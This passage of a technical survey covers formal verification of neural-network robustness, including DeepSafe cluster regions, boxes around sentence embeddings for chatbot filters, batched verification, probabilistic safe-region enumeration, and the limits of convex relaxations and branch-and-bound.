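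The clustering used the ℓ2 norm, whose round regions Reluplex cannot handle. Gopinath and colleagues kept the radius r but ran the verification with the ℓ1 norm. They justified this with the inequality ‖d‖₁ ≤ ‖d‖₂, which is the wrong way round. Squaring the ℓ1 norm gives

(|d1| + … + |dn|)² = d1² + … + dn² + the products 2·|di|·|dj| for every pair i < j.

The products are never negative, so ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₁. The ℓ1 ball of radius r around the centroid therefore lies inside the cluster's ball, which is the ℓ2 ball of the same radius and centre. The method needs this so that any counterexample in the ℓ1 ball is also in the cluster's ball. If the printed inequality were true, the ℓ1 ball would contain the cluster's ball, and a counterexample in the ℓ1 ball could lie outside the cluster's ball.

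Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a "safe" result holds only for the part of the ball that they checked, but they do not calculate how small that part is. In n dimensions, the volumes are

ℓ1 ball: (2r)^n / n!

ℓ2 ball: π^(n/2)·r^n / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For the five inputs of the collision-avoidance network, they are

ℓ1 ball: 32r⁵/120 ≈ 0.267r⁵

ℓ2 ball: 8π²r⁵/15 ≈ 5.264r⁵.

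The ratio is about 0.051, so each of the 18 proofs covers about 5% of its cluster's ball. That ball was already smaller than the cluster's original region, because its radius is the average distance from the centre. If inputs were spread evenly through a five-dimensional ball, their average distance from the centre would be 5/6 of its radius, and a ball of that smaller radius would have about 40% of the volume. The proved part would then be about 2% of the cluster's original region.

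The unchecked part can contain counterexamples, as it does in the example's middle cluster. In the plane, the ℓ1 ball covers 64% of the ℓ2 ball. The point (0.6, 2.1) is in the remaining 36%, at a straight-line distance of 0.85 from the centroid. B scores 2.7 there, so the network labels the point B, although the cluster passed the ℓ1 check.

To cover the whole cluster ball in five dimensions, the ℓ1 ball would need a radius of √5·r, or about 2.24r. Its volume would then be 2.8 times that of the cluster ball, so a counterexample could lie outside the cluster. A verifier that supports the ℓ2 norm would avoid this problem.

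### Results on handwritten digits

On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues used ℓ1 distance for both the clustering and the verification, so the proofs could have covered whole balls. They chose ℓ1 because straight-line distance becomes a less useful measure of similarity as the number of dimensions grows, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions.

The 60,000 images formed 3,029 clusters of a single image and 4,524 larger clusters, which averaged about 13 images each. Reluplex checked the ten densest and found none that was safe for all labels. In eight of them, for each of the nine wrong labels, it found an input at which that label scored at least as high as the right one. In the other two, which were the densest, it did so for eight of the nine labels. The exception in both was the label with the lowest score at the centroid. *DeepSafe* does not specify whether Reluplex ruled this label out or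 ran out of time.

Gopinath and colleagues turned the counterexamples back into images and judged them to be real errors. They included images of a "1" for which the network gave higher scores to "8", "4" and "3". The researchers were not surprised, since small perturbations were already known to fool MNIST networks easily.

The balls may also have been too large. If the average distance in a cluster of "1"s were 30, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, the ball could include images with 30 pixels switched from black to white. That is enough to add a stroke, which can turn a "1" into a "4" or a "7". *DeepSafe* doesn't give the radii, so there is no way to tell how much this affected the result.

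### The label is an assumption

The verifier proves that the network gives one label throughout the region it checks, but it cannot prove that this label is correct. For correctness, DeepSafe relies on the hypothesis that every input within distance r of the centroid has the same true label as the cluster.

*DeepSafe* blurs this distinction. After showing how the queries establish that the cluster's label always has the highest score, it concludes that the hypothesis itself holds. But the hypothesis is about true labels, and the queries check only the network's scores. The abstract of the 2018 version similarly states that all inputs in a safe region are "guaranteed to be classified correctly", which follows only if the hypothesis is true.

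The hypothesis is wrong if the true label changes inside a region, and this can mislead the verification in two ways. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the network may in fact have classified that input correctly, which a person can usually detect by looking at it. If the verifier instead proves the region safe, the network is certainly wrong somewhere in the region, but the proof offers no example to look at. Gopinath and colleagues list this second danger as a limit of their method and attribute it to training data that is not representative enough.

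They defend the hypothesis by arguing that clustering is reliable very close to known inputs, though it would classify poorly elsewhere. A network learns to rely on some input features and ignore others, which helps it with new data but can make it inaccurate close to the data it has seen. Distance to labelled examples is therefore an independent check on the network. The argument is weaker when inputs have many irrelevant features, because these affect the distance as much as the relevant ones do.

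The check is also less independent when there is no labelled data. For that case, Gopinath and colleagues suggest generating random inputs and letting the network label them. A region built this way reflects the network's own mistakes unless the user corrects the labels first.

A later method from the same group, described in Pasareanu's *SafeDNN*, builds regions from the on-or-off states of the network's neurons instead of from labelled clusters. Fixing the state of every neuron up to some layer defines a convex set of inputs, and Reluplex can prove that all of them get the same label. In the example network, both neurons are on when x1 is greater than |x2|, and the label there is A as long as x1 is below 1.25. For ACAS Xu, one such rule is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" for aircraft between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, within certain limits on angle and speed. These rules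 describe what the network does, so an expert still has to judge whether its advice is right.

### Boxes taken from a lookup table

The same-label assumption is much safer when a complete specification exists. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a lookup table of about 121 million aircraft encounters. For an encounter that isn't listed, the original system uses the advice for the nearest one that is. If all the listed encounters in a box have the same advice, and the sides of the box run through listed values, the table gives that advice everywhere in the box. The shared label then follows from the table, although this doesn't show that the table's advice is good.

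The method first groups adjacent table entries with the same advice. It then divides each group into boxes by adding entries one at a time, rejecting any addition that would bring in an entry from outside the group. The gaps between boxes contain the borders where the advice changes, so the method doesn't test the network there. The gaps also include some areas away from any border, and Irfan and colleagues left those areas for later work.

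Boxes have flat sides, which suits verifiers. However, the table records the other aircraft's position as a distance and an angle, while the networks use coordinates in the plane, so some of the sides become curved. Irfan and colleagues replaced these curved sides with straight lines inside the region. As with the ℓ1 ball, every counterexample is valid, but a thin part of the region goes unchecked.

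When DeepSafe finds a counterexample, the cluster no longer counts as a safe region, even if only a small part of it is affected. Irfan and colleagues instead split the box and check the pieces, and keep splitting until each side of a piece is 5% of that input's full range. They report the share of the box's volume that they proved robust. This share is a lower bound, because a small piece counts as not robust even if only a fraction of it gets the wrong advice.

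They tested 45 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, on a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. The median time per box was 3 seconds. The median network was robust on 99.66% of the volume checked, 41 of the 45 were robust on more than 95%, and the worst was robust on 67%. These figures apply inside the boxes. Across all the table's entries, the networks choose the same advice as the table 94.4% of the time, and much of the disagreement probably lies near the borders that the boxes leave out.

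Irfan and colleagues found counterexamples for every network, so they also studied whether wrong advice could lead to a collision. They divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million cells and used a verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give in each. From these, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step. They assumed that both aircraft keep a constant speed, that the other aircraft doesn't turn, and that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. Under these assumptions, the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same height, twice the required 500 feet. When the turn rates of both aircraft could vary by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 475 feet. That was too little to prove safety, although the shortfall may come from approximations in the calculation.

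## Whether grouping inputs widens the proof or only speeds it up

Gopinath and colleagues grouped inputs so that a proof would cover inputs outside the data set. Some later researchers have grouped inputs for the same reason. Others keep the usual small balls around known inputs and group them only to share work between the proofs, which saves time but covers no inputs outside those balls.

### Boxes around sentences

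Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, try to make proofs cover more text inputs. They intend their two classifiers as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so the chatbot can answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries, so the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. People can phrase the same question in many ways, so a proof about one sentence is of little use.

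An embedding model first turns each sentence into a vector, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. In the first set of experiments, the vector had 30 entries and the classifier had 128 hidden neurons. The verifier checks only this small classifier and takes the embedding as given. Most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence, so a verified region may contain no real sentence except the one at its centre.

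The regions are boxes. For each coordinate, a box runs from the smallest to the largest value found in a group of sentences. Casadio and colleagues compared several ways to choose the group:

- One box encloses every sentence of the target class. If a sentence of the other class lies inside, an algorithm moves one side of the box just past it, choosing the side that cuts off the fewest wanted sentences.
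- Between 50 and 250 smaller boxes each enclose a cluster found by k-means, with the same trimming.
- A separate box for each sentence encloses the sentence and its variations, such as versions with typing errors, missing words or new phrasing.
- A cube of fixed size surrounds each sentence.

A box often includes corners far from any of its points. The middle cluster in the DeepSafe example contained (−1, 2.5), (0, 1.5) and (1, 0.5). An upright box around them includes the corner (1, 2.5), where class B scores 3.5 and class A scores 2.5. But the three points lie on a straight line, so a box turned by 45 degrees shrinks to the segment between them. B scores at most 2 on that segment, and the network labels all of it A. Casadio and colleagues rotate their data in a similar way so that the boxes fit more closely.

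### Large boxes fail and small ones are nearly empty

To test coverage, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variations of the questions about machine identity and 11,209 variations of the medical queries. They checked the regions with ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on abstract interpretation. For classifiers with ordinary training, the results were:

| Regions | Identity: regions proved | Medical: regions proved | Identity: variations inside | Medical: variations inside |
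|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trimmed box | 0% | 0% | 50.9% | 37.1% |
| 250 clusters | 0.4% | 4.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0% | 5.0% | 38.5% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variations | 1.8% | 50.1% | 47.7% | 28.7% |
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The last two columns count the variations inside any region, whether or not ERAN proved it. ERAN could prove most of the smallest cubes, but for the medical data those cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 variations.

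Clustering did not solve this problem. With 50 clusters, ERAN proved none of the boxes, and training the classifier on worst-case points inside the regions raised the best cluster result only to 6%. The trimming may partly explain these low results. It moves the side of the box just past an unwanted sentence, so points very close to that sentence can remain inside. If the classifier correctly gives those points the other label, no verifier can prove the box. ERAN is also incomplete, so some of the clusters it failed to prove may be safe.

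The boxes around variations did better because of their shape. They are longest in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence. For the identity questions, they had about the same volume as the ±0.05 cubes, but Marabou, a complete verifier that builds on Reluplex, proved 11.7% of the boxes and only 1.8% of the cubes. With worst-case training inside the boxes, Marabou proved 45.1% of them for identity questions and 82.2% for medical queries. α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the medical boxes.

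### How new the unseen sentences were

Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.7% in the table as the share of new sentences inside verified boxes. But even Marabou verified only 11.7% of those boxes for the classifier with ordinary training.

A later experiment counted only the proved boxes and used a wider range of variations, including rephrasings by the language model Vicuna. In the best case for identity questions, Marabou proved 21.9% of the boxes, and these contained 21.7% of the variations. For medical queries, the figures were 73.5% and 70.6%.

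In all 14 runs, the share of boxes proved and the share of variations covered differed by at most about three percentage points. One would expect this if most variations lay in the box of the sentence they came from and few lay in any other. Both the boxes and the test sentences came from applying the same kinds of alteration to the same data sets, so the result is weak evidence about what users would type. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that several medical queries appear in neither the data set nor the proved boxes.

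### Sentences with another meaning

Like DeepSafe, this method assumes that every point in a region should have the same label. The assumption is harder to check for text, because nobody can turn an arbitrary point of the embedding space back into a sentence and read it.

For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human. If it falls inside a proved box, the classifier will certainly mislabel it.

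Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. To measure it, they generated variations of sentences from the other class and counted the proved boxes that contained at least one. They found none for medical queries and at most 3 out of 3,400 boxes for identity questions. One of these boxes contained "You a chump", a variation of "Are you a chump?" The reported error rate of 0.09% is a share of all 3,400 boxes, but Marabou had proved only about 744 of them in that run, so the rate among proved boxes was about 0.4%.

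The measure also misses sentences that began in the target class and changed meaning when Vicuna rephrased them. Two annotators each judged 50 rephrasings from the identity data set. One found the label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%, but they often disagreed about which ones, so these rates are uncertain. Discarding rephrasings whose embeddings lie far from the original removes some bad ones, but this filter relies on the same embedding model whose errors it is supposed to catch.

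### Sharing a proof between known inputs

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) groups inputs only to save time. Its tool, BaVerLy, takes a set of images and decides for each one whether the network is robust in the surrounding ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius ε. BaVerLy is sound and complete, so it gives the same guarantee as checking every ball separately.

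Joining the balls at the input would create a region full of unrelated images. Even the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while the main experiments used an ε of 0.1 or less. BaVerLy joins balls in an intermediate layer instead, where images of the same class tend to produce more similar values:

1. It runs the network on every image and records which ReLUs are on. A neuron that is on for one image and off for another would be unstable in a region containing both, so BaVerLy looks for images with few such differences.
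2. It arranges the images in a tree of nested clusters and takes a small batch from one branch.
3. It bounds the values of each ball separately up to the chosen layer, which gives one box per ball.
4. It describes the rest of the network with a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ball has a variable that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and it selects the box from which the layer's values come.
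5. If the program has no solution with a wrong label, every ball in the batch is robust. Otherwise, the variable that equals 1 identifies a suspect. BaVerLy checks that ball alone through the whole network, sets its variable to 0 and continues with the others.

The example network shows why step 4 keeps the boxes separate. Take balls of ℓ∞ radius 0.1 around (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the first, a1 lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and a2 between 0 and 0.2. For the second, the two ranges are swapped. In either box the rival score is at most 2.4, which is below 2.5, so both balls are robust. One large box around both would allow a1 = a2 = 2.2 and a rival score of 4.4, which is above 2.5, so it would not prove robustness.

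A suspect may still be robust, because its box can contain values that no input in the ball produces. Large batches also loosen the bounds in later layers, and small ones save little work, so BaVerLy learns which batch size lets it prove the most balls robust per unit of time. In the main experiments, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen capped batches at four images for the larger convolutional networks and eight for the others.

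The tests used networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For sets of about 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify, the single-ball verifier it extends. The speed-up ranged from 1.4 to 4.1, and in the best case the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. For 100 images from mixed classes, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.6.

Larger sets make it easier to find similar images. With 1,000 images instead of 10, the time per ball fell by a factor of up to four. But this test used ε = 0.00001, which is much smaller than one brightness step in a stored image, so each ball contained no other image that could occur in the data.

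Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tested grouping at the input, putting a single box around the input balls of each batch and removing the step that isolates suspects. In ten hours, this version proved at most 2 balls robust from a set of 100 images, whereas BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours. Part of the difference comes from removing that step, so the experiment doesn't show how much comes from joining the balls at the input.

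### Templates proved in advance

A successful BaVerLy proof covers more than the balls in the batch. It shows that every vector in the intermediate boxes leads to the right label, so any other input that produces one of those vectors gets the same label. BaVerLy does not use this extra coverage, but Fischer and colleagues based an earlier method on it in 2022.

As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe it, Fischer and colleagues first verify many balls around training inputs. They collect the sets of values that these balls produce at an intermediate layer, then cluster and enlarge the sets to form templates. An exact verifier checks that every vector in a template leads to the same label. To verify a new ball, they propagate it to that layer and check whether the result fits inside a template. If it does, the proof is complete. Otherwise, propagation continues as usual.

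The templates can therefore help with inputs that arrive after the verifier has proved the templates. But the verifier still has to propagate each new ball through the early layers before it can check whether a template applies. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report a best speed-up of 1.21 and say that generating the templates takes several hours. The method competes with their own, and its speed-up is measured against DeepZ, a much faster baseline than MIPVerify.

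The templates also have the same limits as incomplete verification. On one convolutional network at ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 56 of 88 correctly classified images robust, while BaVerLy proved 69.

### Finding safe regions without clusters

A verifier can also search for large safe regions directly. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known input and uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest input that violates the required property. The distance between the two is the radius of the largest ball around the known input inside which every input satisfies the property.

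One version of LEVIS, LEVIS-α, then finds violating inputs in several directions and averages their positions to get a new centre. It repeats this until the radius hardly changes, which should leave a large ball that touches the boundary of the safe space in at least two places. LEVIS-β combines many balls to cover more of the space.

In the example network, the largest safe ℓ∞ ball around (0, 0) has radius 1.25. Moving the centre to (−1, 0) increases the radius to 1.75. If inputs can come from the whole plane, the ball keeps growing as the centre moves further left, because the network labels every point there A. LEVIS-α prevents endless growth by assuming a bounded safe space, but the network still determines where the ball stops, so the ball can extend into an area where the network's label is consistent but wrong. DeepSafe instead sets the radius by the spread of the labelled data.

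Chehade and colleagues also offer a variant that is up to six times faster. It replaces most whole-number variables with continuous ones and came within 0.004 of the exact optimum in their experiments. The result is certain only if the faster solver assigns each neuron an on-or-off state that is correct throughout the ball. Otherwise, the solver may miss the nearest violation and report a ball that contains it.

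Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, take on the more ambitious problem of listing every safe region in a given input domain. An exact method could split the domain in half repeatedly and run a complete verifier on each part until every part was entirely safe or entirely unsafe. But adding up the volumes of the listed regions would give the total safe volume, which is #P-hard to compute. Problems in #P involve counting solutions rather than only deciding whether one exists, as in NP, and no efficient algorithm is known for any #P-hard problem.

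The ε-ProVe method replaces the verifier with random sampling. It runs the network on n random points from a box and records the smallest and largest margins. It marks the box safe if the smallest margin is at least zero, and unsafe if the largest is negative. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size.

A relaxation gives a range of outputs that is too wide, whereas sampling usually gives one that is too narrow. The guarantee is accordingly weaker. With confidence

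1 − R^n,

at least a fraction R of the box is safe. To establish that at least 99% of a box is safe with 99% confidence, ε-ProVe needs 459 points. This number depends on neither the size of the network nor the number of inputs.

The guarantee allows a box marked "safe" to contain counterexamples. If the correct class in the example network scored 1.99, counterexamples would fill about one four-hundredth of the square. A sample of 459 points would miss them nearly one time in three, and ε-ProVe would then mark the square safe. The claim that at least 99% of the square is safe would be true, but the network would not be robust, and an attacker could search for the unsafe strip. The 99% confidence also applies to each box separately, so a list of a thousand boxes could include about ten that are less than 99% safe.

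### The share of future inputs

Casadio and colleagues come closest to measuring how many future inputs would fall in proved regions, but they use generated variations of known sentences. They also compare volumes. For identity questions, all the boxes around variations together fill at most about 6 × 10^−23 of the box enclosing the training sentences, even counting boxes that no verifier has proved.

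Shares of volume this small are normal when there are many inputs. Suppose a region spans 90% of the range of every input. The share of the space it fills is 0.9 multiplied by itself once per input. Filling the space with boxes half as wide as each range takes 2^n boxes for n inputs:

| Number of inputs | Example | Share filled by a region spanning 90% of each range | Half-width boxes needed to fill the space |
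|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | collision avoidance | 0.59 | 32 |
| 30 | sentence embeddings | 0.04 | about 1.1 billion |
| 784 | MNIST images | about 10^−36 | about 10^236 |

With five inputs, a moderate number of boxes can cover much of the space, which helps explain why Irfan and colleagues could use boxes from a lookup table. With hundreds of inputs, neither LEVIS nor clustering could cover the space unless a few regions spanned nearly the full range of almost every input.

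But real inputs are not spread evenly, so the share of volume is a poor guide to the share of future inputs. In the text experiments, the single trimmed box fills about a millionth of the space around the training sentences but contains half of the generated variations. The boxes around variations contain nearly as many, though they have only about 5 × 10^−17 of the single box's volume.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that no two MNIST test images are closer than 0.33, so a proof for the ball with ε = 0.1 around one test image never covers another. A wider region could contain several images, but attempts to prove such regions robust have mostly failed. The MNIST clusters that Gopinath and colleagues checked all contained counterexamples, and ERAN proved very few of the sentence clusters robust. DeepSafe did better on the collision-avoidance network, which has only five inputs.

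Coverage would be simple to measure by setting aside some real inputs before forming the groups, then counting how many fall in the proved regions. DeepSafe uses all the labelled data for clustering, including the test data, so none is left for this. The sampling rule behind ε-ProVe would work here too. If 459 fresh inputs all fell in proved regions, one could conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of future inputs from the same source would too. The number of fresh inputs needed would be the same whether they had five dimensions or 784.

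## Tighter bounds or more case splitting

When a relaxation leaves a query undecided, the verifier can either compute a tighter relaxation of the whole problem or split the problem into cases and bound each one quickly. A tighter relaxation takes longer to compute but may settle the query without splitting. Splitting keeps each bound quick to compute, but every neuron the verifier splits on can double the number of cases.

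### The example network both ways

In the example network, the correct class scores 2.5 and the triangle relaxation bounds the rival score at 3, so the query is undecided. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of the first neuron's input, x1 + x2:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0. The rival score is a2, which is at most 2.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then a1 = x1 + x2. With the triangle's upper line for a2, the rival score is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which still reaches 3.

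The verifier has to split the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0 again, on the second neuron. The rival score is then 2·x1 if that neuron is on and x1 + x2 if it is off, and neither exceeds 2. The verifier thus proves the network robust with three cases, one fewer than the four on/off combinations of the two neurons.

The alternative is a constraint that covers both neurons. The sum a1 + a2 is a convex function of the input, so over the square it never rises above a flat surface through its values at the corners. Those values are 2 at the two corners with x1 = 1, and 0 at the two with x1 = −1. Therefore

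a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2,

which proves robustness without any split. Adding the two separate triangles gave only x1 + 2. However, the verifier first has to find this constraint. Checking corners is easy with two inputs, but a box with n inputs has 2^n of them.

### The barrier for single neurons

Wong and Kolter's method, DeepZ and CROWN differ mainly in the lines they use to bound each neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that none of them can give a better bound than a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU, with the tightest limits l and u that such programs can supply. In the example network, the limits of −2 and 2 are already exact, so none of these methods can improve on the bound of 3.

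The barrier also applies to the dual of the original problem, even though the dual doesn't relax the ReLUs. The dual attaches a multiplier to each equation a = ReLU(z) and minimises over z and a. This minimisation separates into one small problem per neuron, each with a linear objective. A linear function has the same minimum over the bent graph of a ReLU as over the triangle around it, so the dual gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues prove this for most common activation functions.

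To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best possible bound directly. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to get its limits, and then one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's fast method, an exact solver with a limit of one hour per image, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack. The table gives results on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The robust error is the share of test images for which the network mislabels some point in the region. The exact solver gives lower and upper bounds on this error, while each relaxation gives only an upper bound, equal to 100% minus the certified accuracy.

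| Training | ε | Robust error, from the exact solver | Bound from the best linear program | Bound from Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2% to 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

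At ε = 0.1, the best linear program lowered the bound by about ten percentage points for the network trained on attacked images. The exact solver lowered it by another 27 points, so at least 27% of the test images were robust but could not be verified by any single-neuron relaxation. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's own bound had a gap of less than three points, presumably because training had adapted its weights to the relaxation.

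Salman and colleagues also measured the largest ε each method could prove safe, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, PGD found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the largest distance the best linear program could prove safe. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Some of this gap may come from the attack, which does not always find the nearest adversarial example.

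The barrier applies when the limits l and u must hold for every input in the region. In Ehlers's repeated linear programs and Koller and colleagues' input refinement, the limits need to hold only for inputs that could still be counterexamples, which is why both methods could prove the example network robust with single-neuron relaxations.

A verifier can also bound one neuron more tightly by looking at the inputs behind z. The triangle depends only on z, so it treats every input with the same z alike. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together. In the example network, x1 is at most 1 and neither 1 + x2 nor 1 − x2 is ever negative, so

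a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, without any constraint that involves both neurons. The paper reports that a fast propagation method built on such inequalities gave better results than the strongest method limited by the barrier.

### What a relaxation can express

The experiments do not show whether a better-designed network could avoid the looseness. Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. A series of theorems concerns which functions have at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact on every input box.

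Intervals have the strictest limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, some true specification over those points cannot be proved with intervals. It also proves that for any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify so that its robustness at radius α can be proved with intervals. The number of points needed grows in proportion to 1/α.

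A later result from the same group shows that no ReLU network for |x| has an exact interval analysis. An interval bound on a sum is exact only if all the terms reach their maximum at the same input. On a short interval from −δ to δ, |x| is largest at both ends, so every term must be too, and at least one term must be smaller in the middle. The same reasoning applies to the sum that feeds that term, and so on back to the first layer, where every value is a linear function of x and can't be larger at both ends than in the middle.

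Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compared the common relaxations on continuous piecewise linear functions:

| Relaxation | Functions of one input it can bound exactly | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | increasing or decreasing | no |
| DeepPoly and triangle | increasing or decreasing, and convex | no |
| Several neurons jointly | all | yes |

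Intervals work for an increasing function because a network can build it from steps that all rise together and so reach their maxima at the same input. For a convex function of one input, the triangle's upper lines are chords between the same two end points. These chords add up to the chord of the whole function, with no excess. A joint relaxation of a whole layer works for any function of one input because one hidden layer can compute it.

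With two inputs, the triangle fails even on the maximum, which the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes with a single ReLU. On the square from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives 1.5. Baader and colleagues show that no other finite ReLU network does better on every box:

1. They choose a small area around a point with x1 = x2, small enough that each ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly along that line.
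2. They show that the network can then be simplified, one layer at a time, to a linear function plus one ReLU of x1 − x2. No step makes the triangle bound looser.
3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), so the triangle bound is too high.

These results concern exact bounds. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that error of the function's true bounds. The obstacle to useful interval bounds is therefore finding and training such a network.

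### Relaxing many neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several ReLUs jointly, for example with a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the barrier remains however many neurons each group contains, contrary to what researchers had hoped.

Their example starts with the square from −1 to 1 and a layer with two neurons,

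u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), because the two neurons' outputs add up to at most 1 when both are on. The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 for every output the layer can produce.

The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains the possible outputs also contains (1, 1), which is not a possible output. If each constraint links only neighbouring layers, later layers cannot exclude this point, because every value that enters a relaxed layer has at least one permitted output. The best lower bound is therefore 0 or less. A network whose margin was this function minus 1/2 would be robust, but no relaxation that handles the layers one at a time could prove it.

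A relaxation that handles several layers together can solve this example. Mao and colleagues make such a relaxation fail by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no group it handles reaches from one half of the network to the other. This works for relaxations that handle any fixed share of the layers below 100% at once, and multiplying the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks.

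They also prove that for any ReLU network and region, another network computes the same function on that region and has exact multi-neuron bounds. The construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires the answer that the verifier is looking for. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on the maximum. But Baader and colleagues required exact bounds on every box, and this theorem fixes one region in advance. On one fixed region, clipping helps intervals as well. For example,

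1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2))

equals the maximum of x1 and x2 on the square from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly between 0 and 1.

The two kinds of relaxation do give different bounds for the maximum itself. If the verifier relaxes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) jointly with its inputs, it obtains ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 on this square, so the bound is exactly 1. The corresponding constraints are exact on every other box too.

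### Searching through cases exactly

A convex relaxation alone therefore cannot be complete for all networks, so a complete verifier has to split cases at some point. Early exact methods used general solvers to do the splitting.

Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input z and output a, and at first ignores the rule a = ReLU(z). The simplex algorithm finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If a neuron's z and a break the rule, Reluplex changes one of them to repair it and then restores the linear constraints, which may make another neuron break the rule. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it a set number of times, so neurons that need few or no repairs are never split. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex can still take several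 hours to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

A mixed-integer program describes the same choice with a variable δ for each unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

The constraints force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. A general solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the constraints then gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle, so the solver starts from the same relaxation as Ehlers. It then fixes one δ at a time to 0 or 1. Tighter limits l and u tighten the starting relaxation and leave fewer neurons unstable.

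Salman and colleagues used this encoding, in an implementation by Tjeng and colleagues, as their exact solver. It finished within the hour on every image for the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. On the other networks it often ran out of time, so the table gives a range for them.

Both solvers are forms of branch and bound, which specialised verifiers apply directly:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current case. If it is positive, the case is closed.
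2. Otherwise, run the network on a likely bad input from this case. If the label is wrong, this is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If not, choose an unstable neuron and create one case with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.
4. Repeat until no case remains open.

For a ReLU network, the search must end because each split fixes one more neuron, and once all are fixed, a linear program gives the exact margin. How soon it ends depends on the order of the splits. Koller and colleagues list rules for choosing the next neuron to split, such as taking the one with the largest relaxation error or the one whose value appears to affect the output most.

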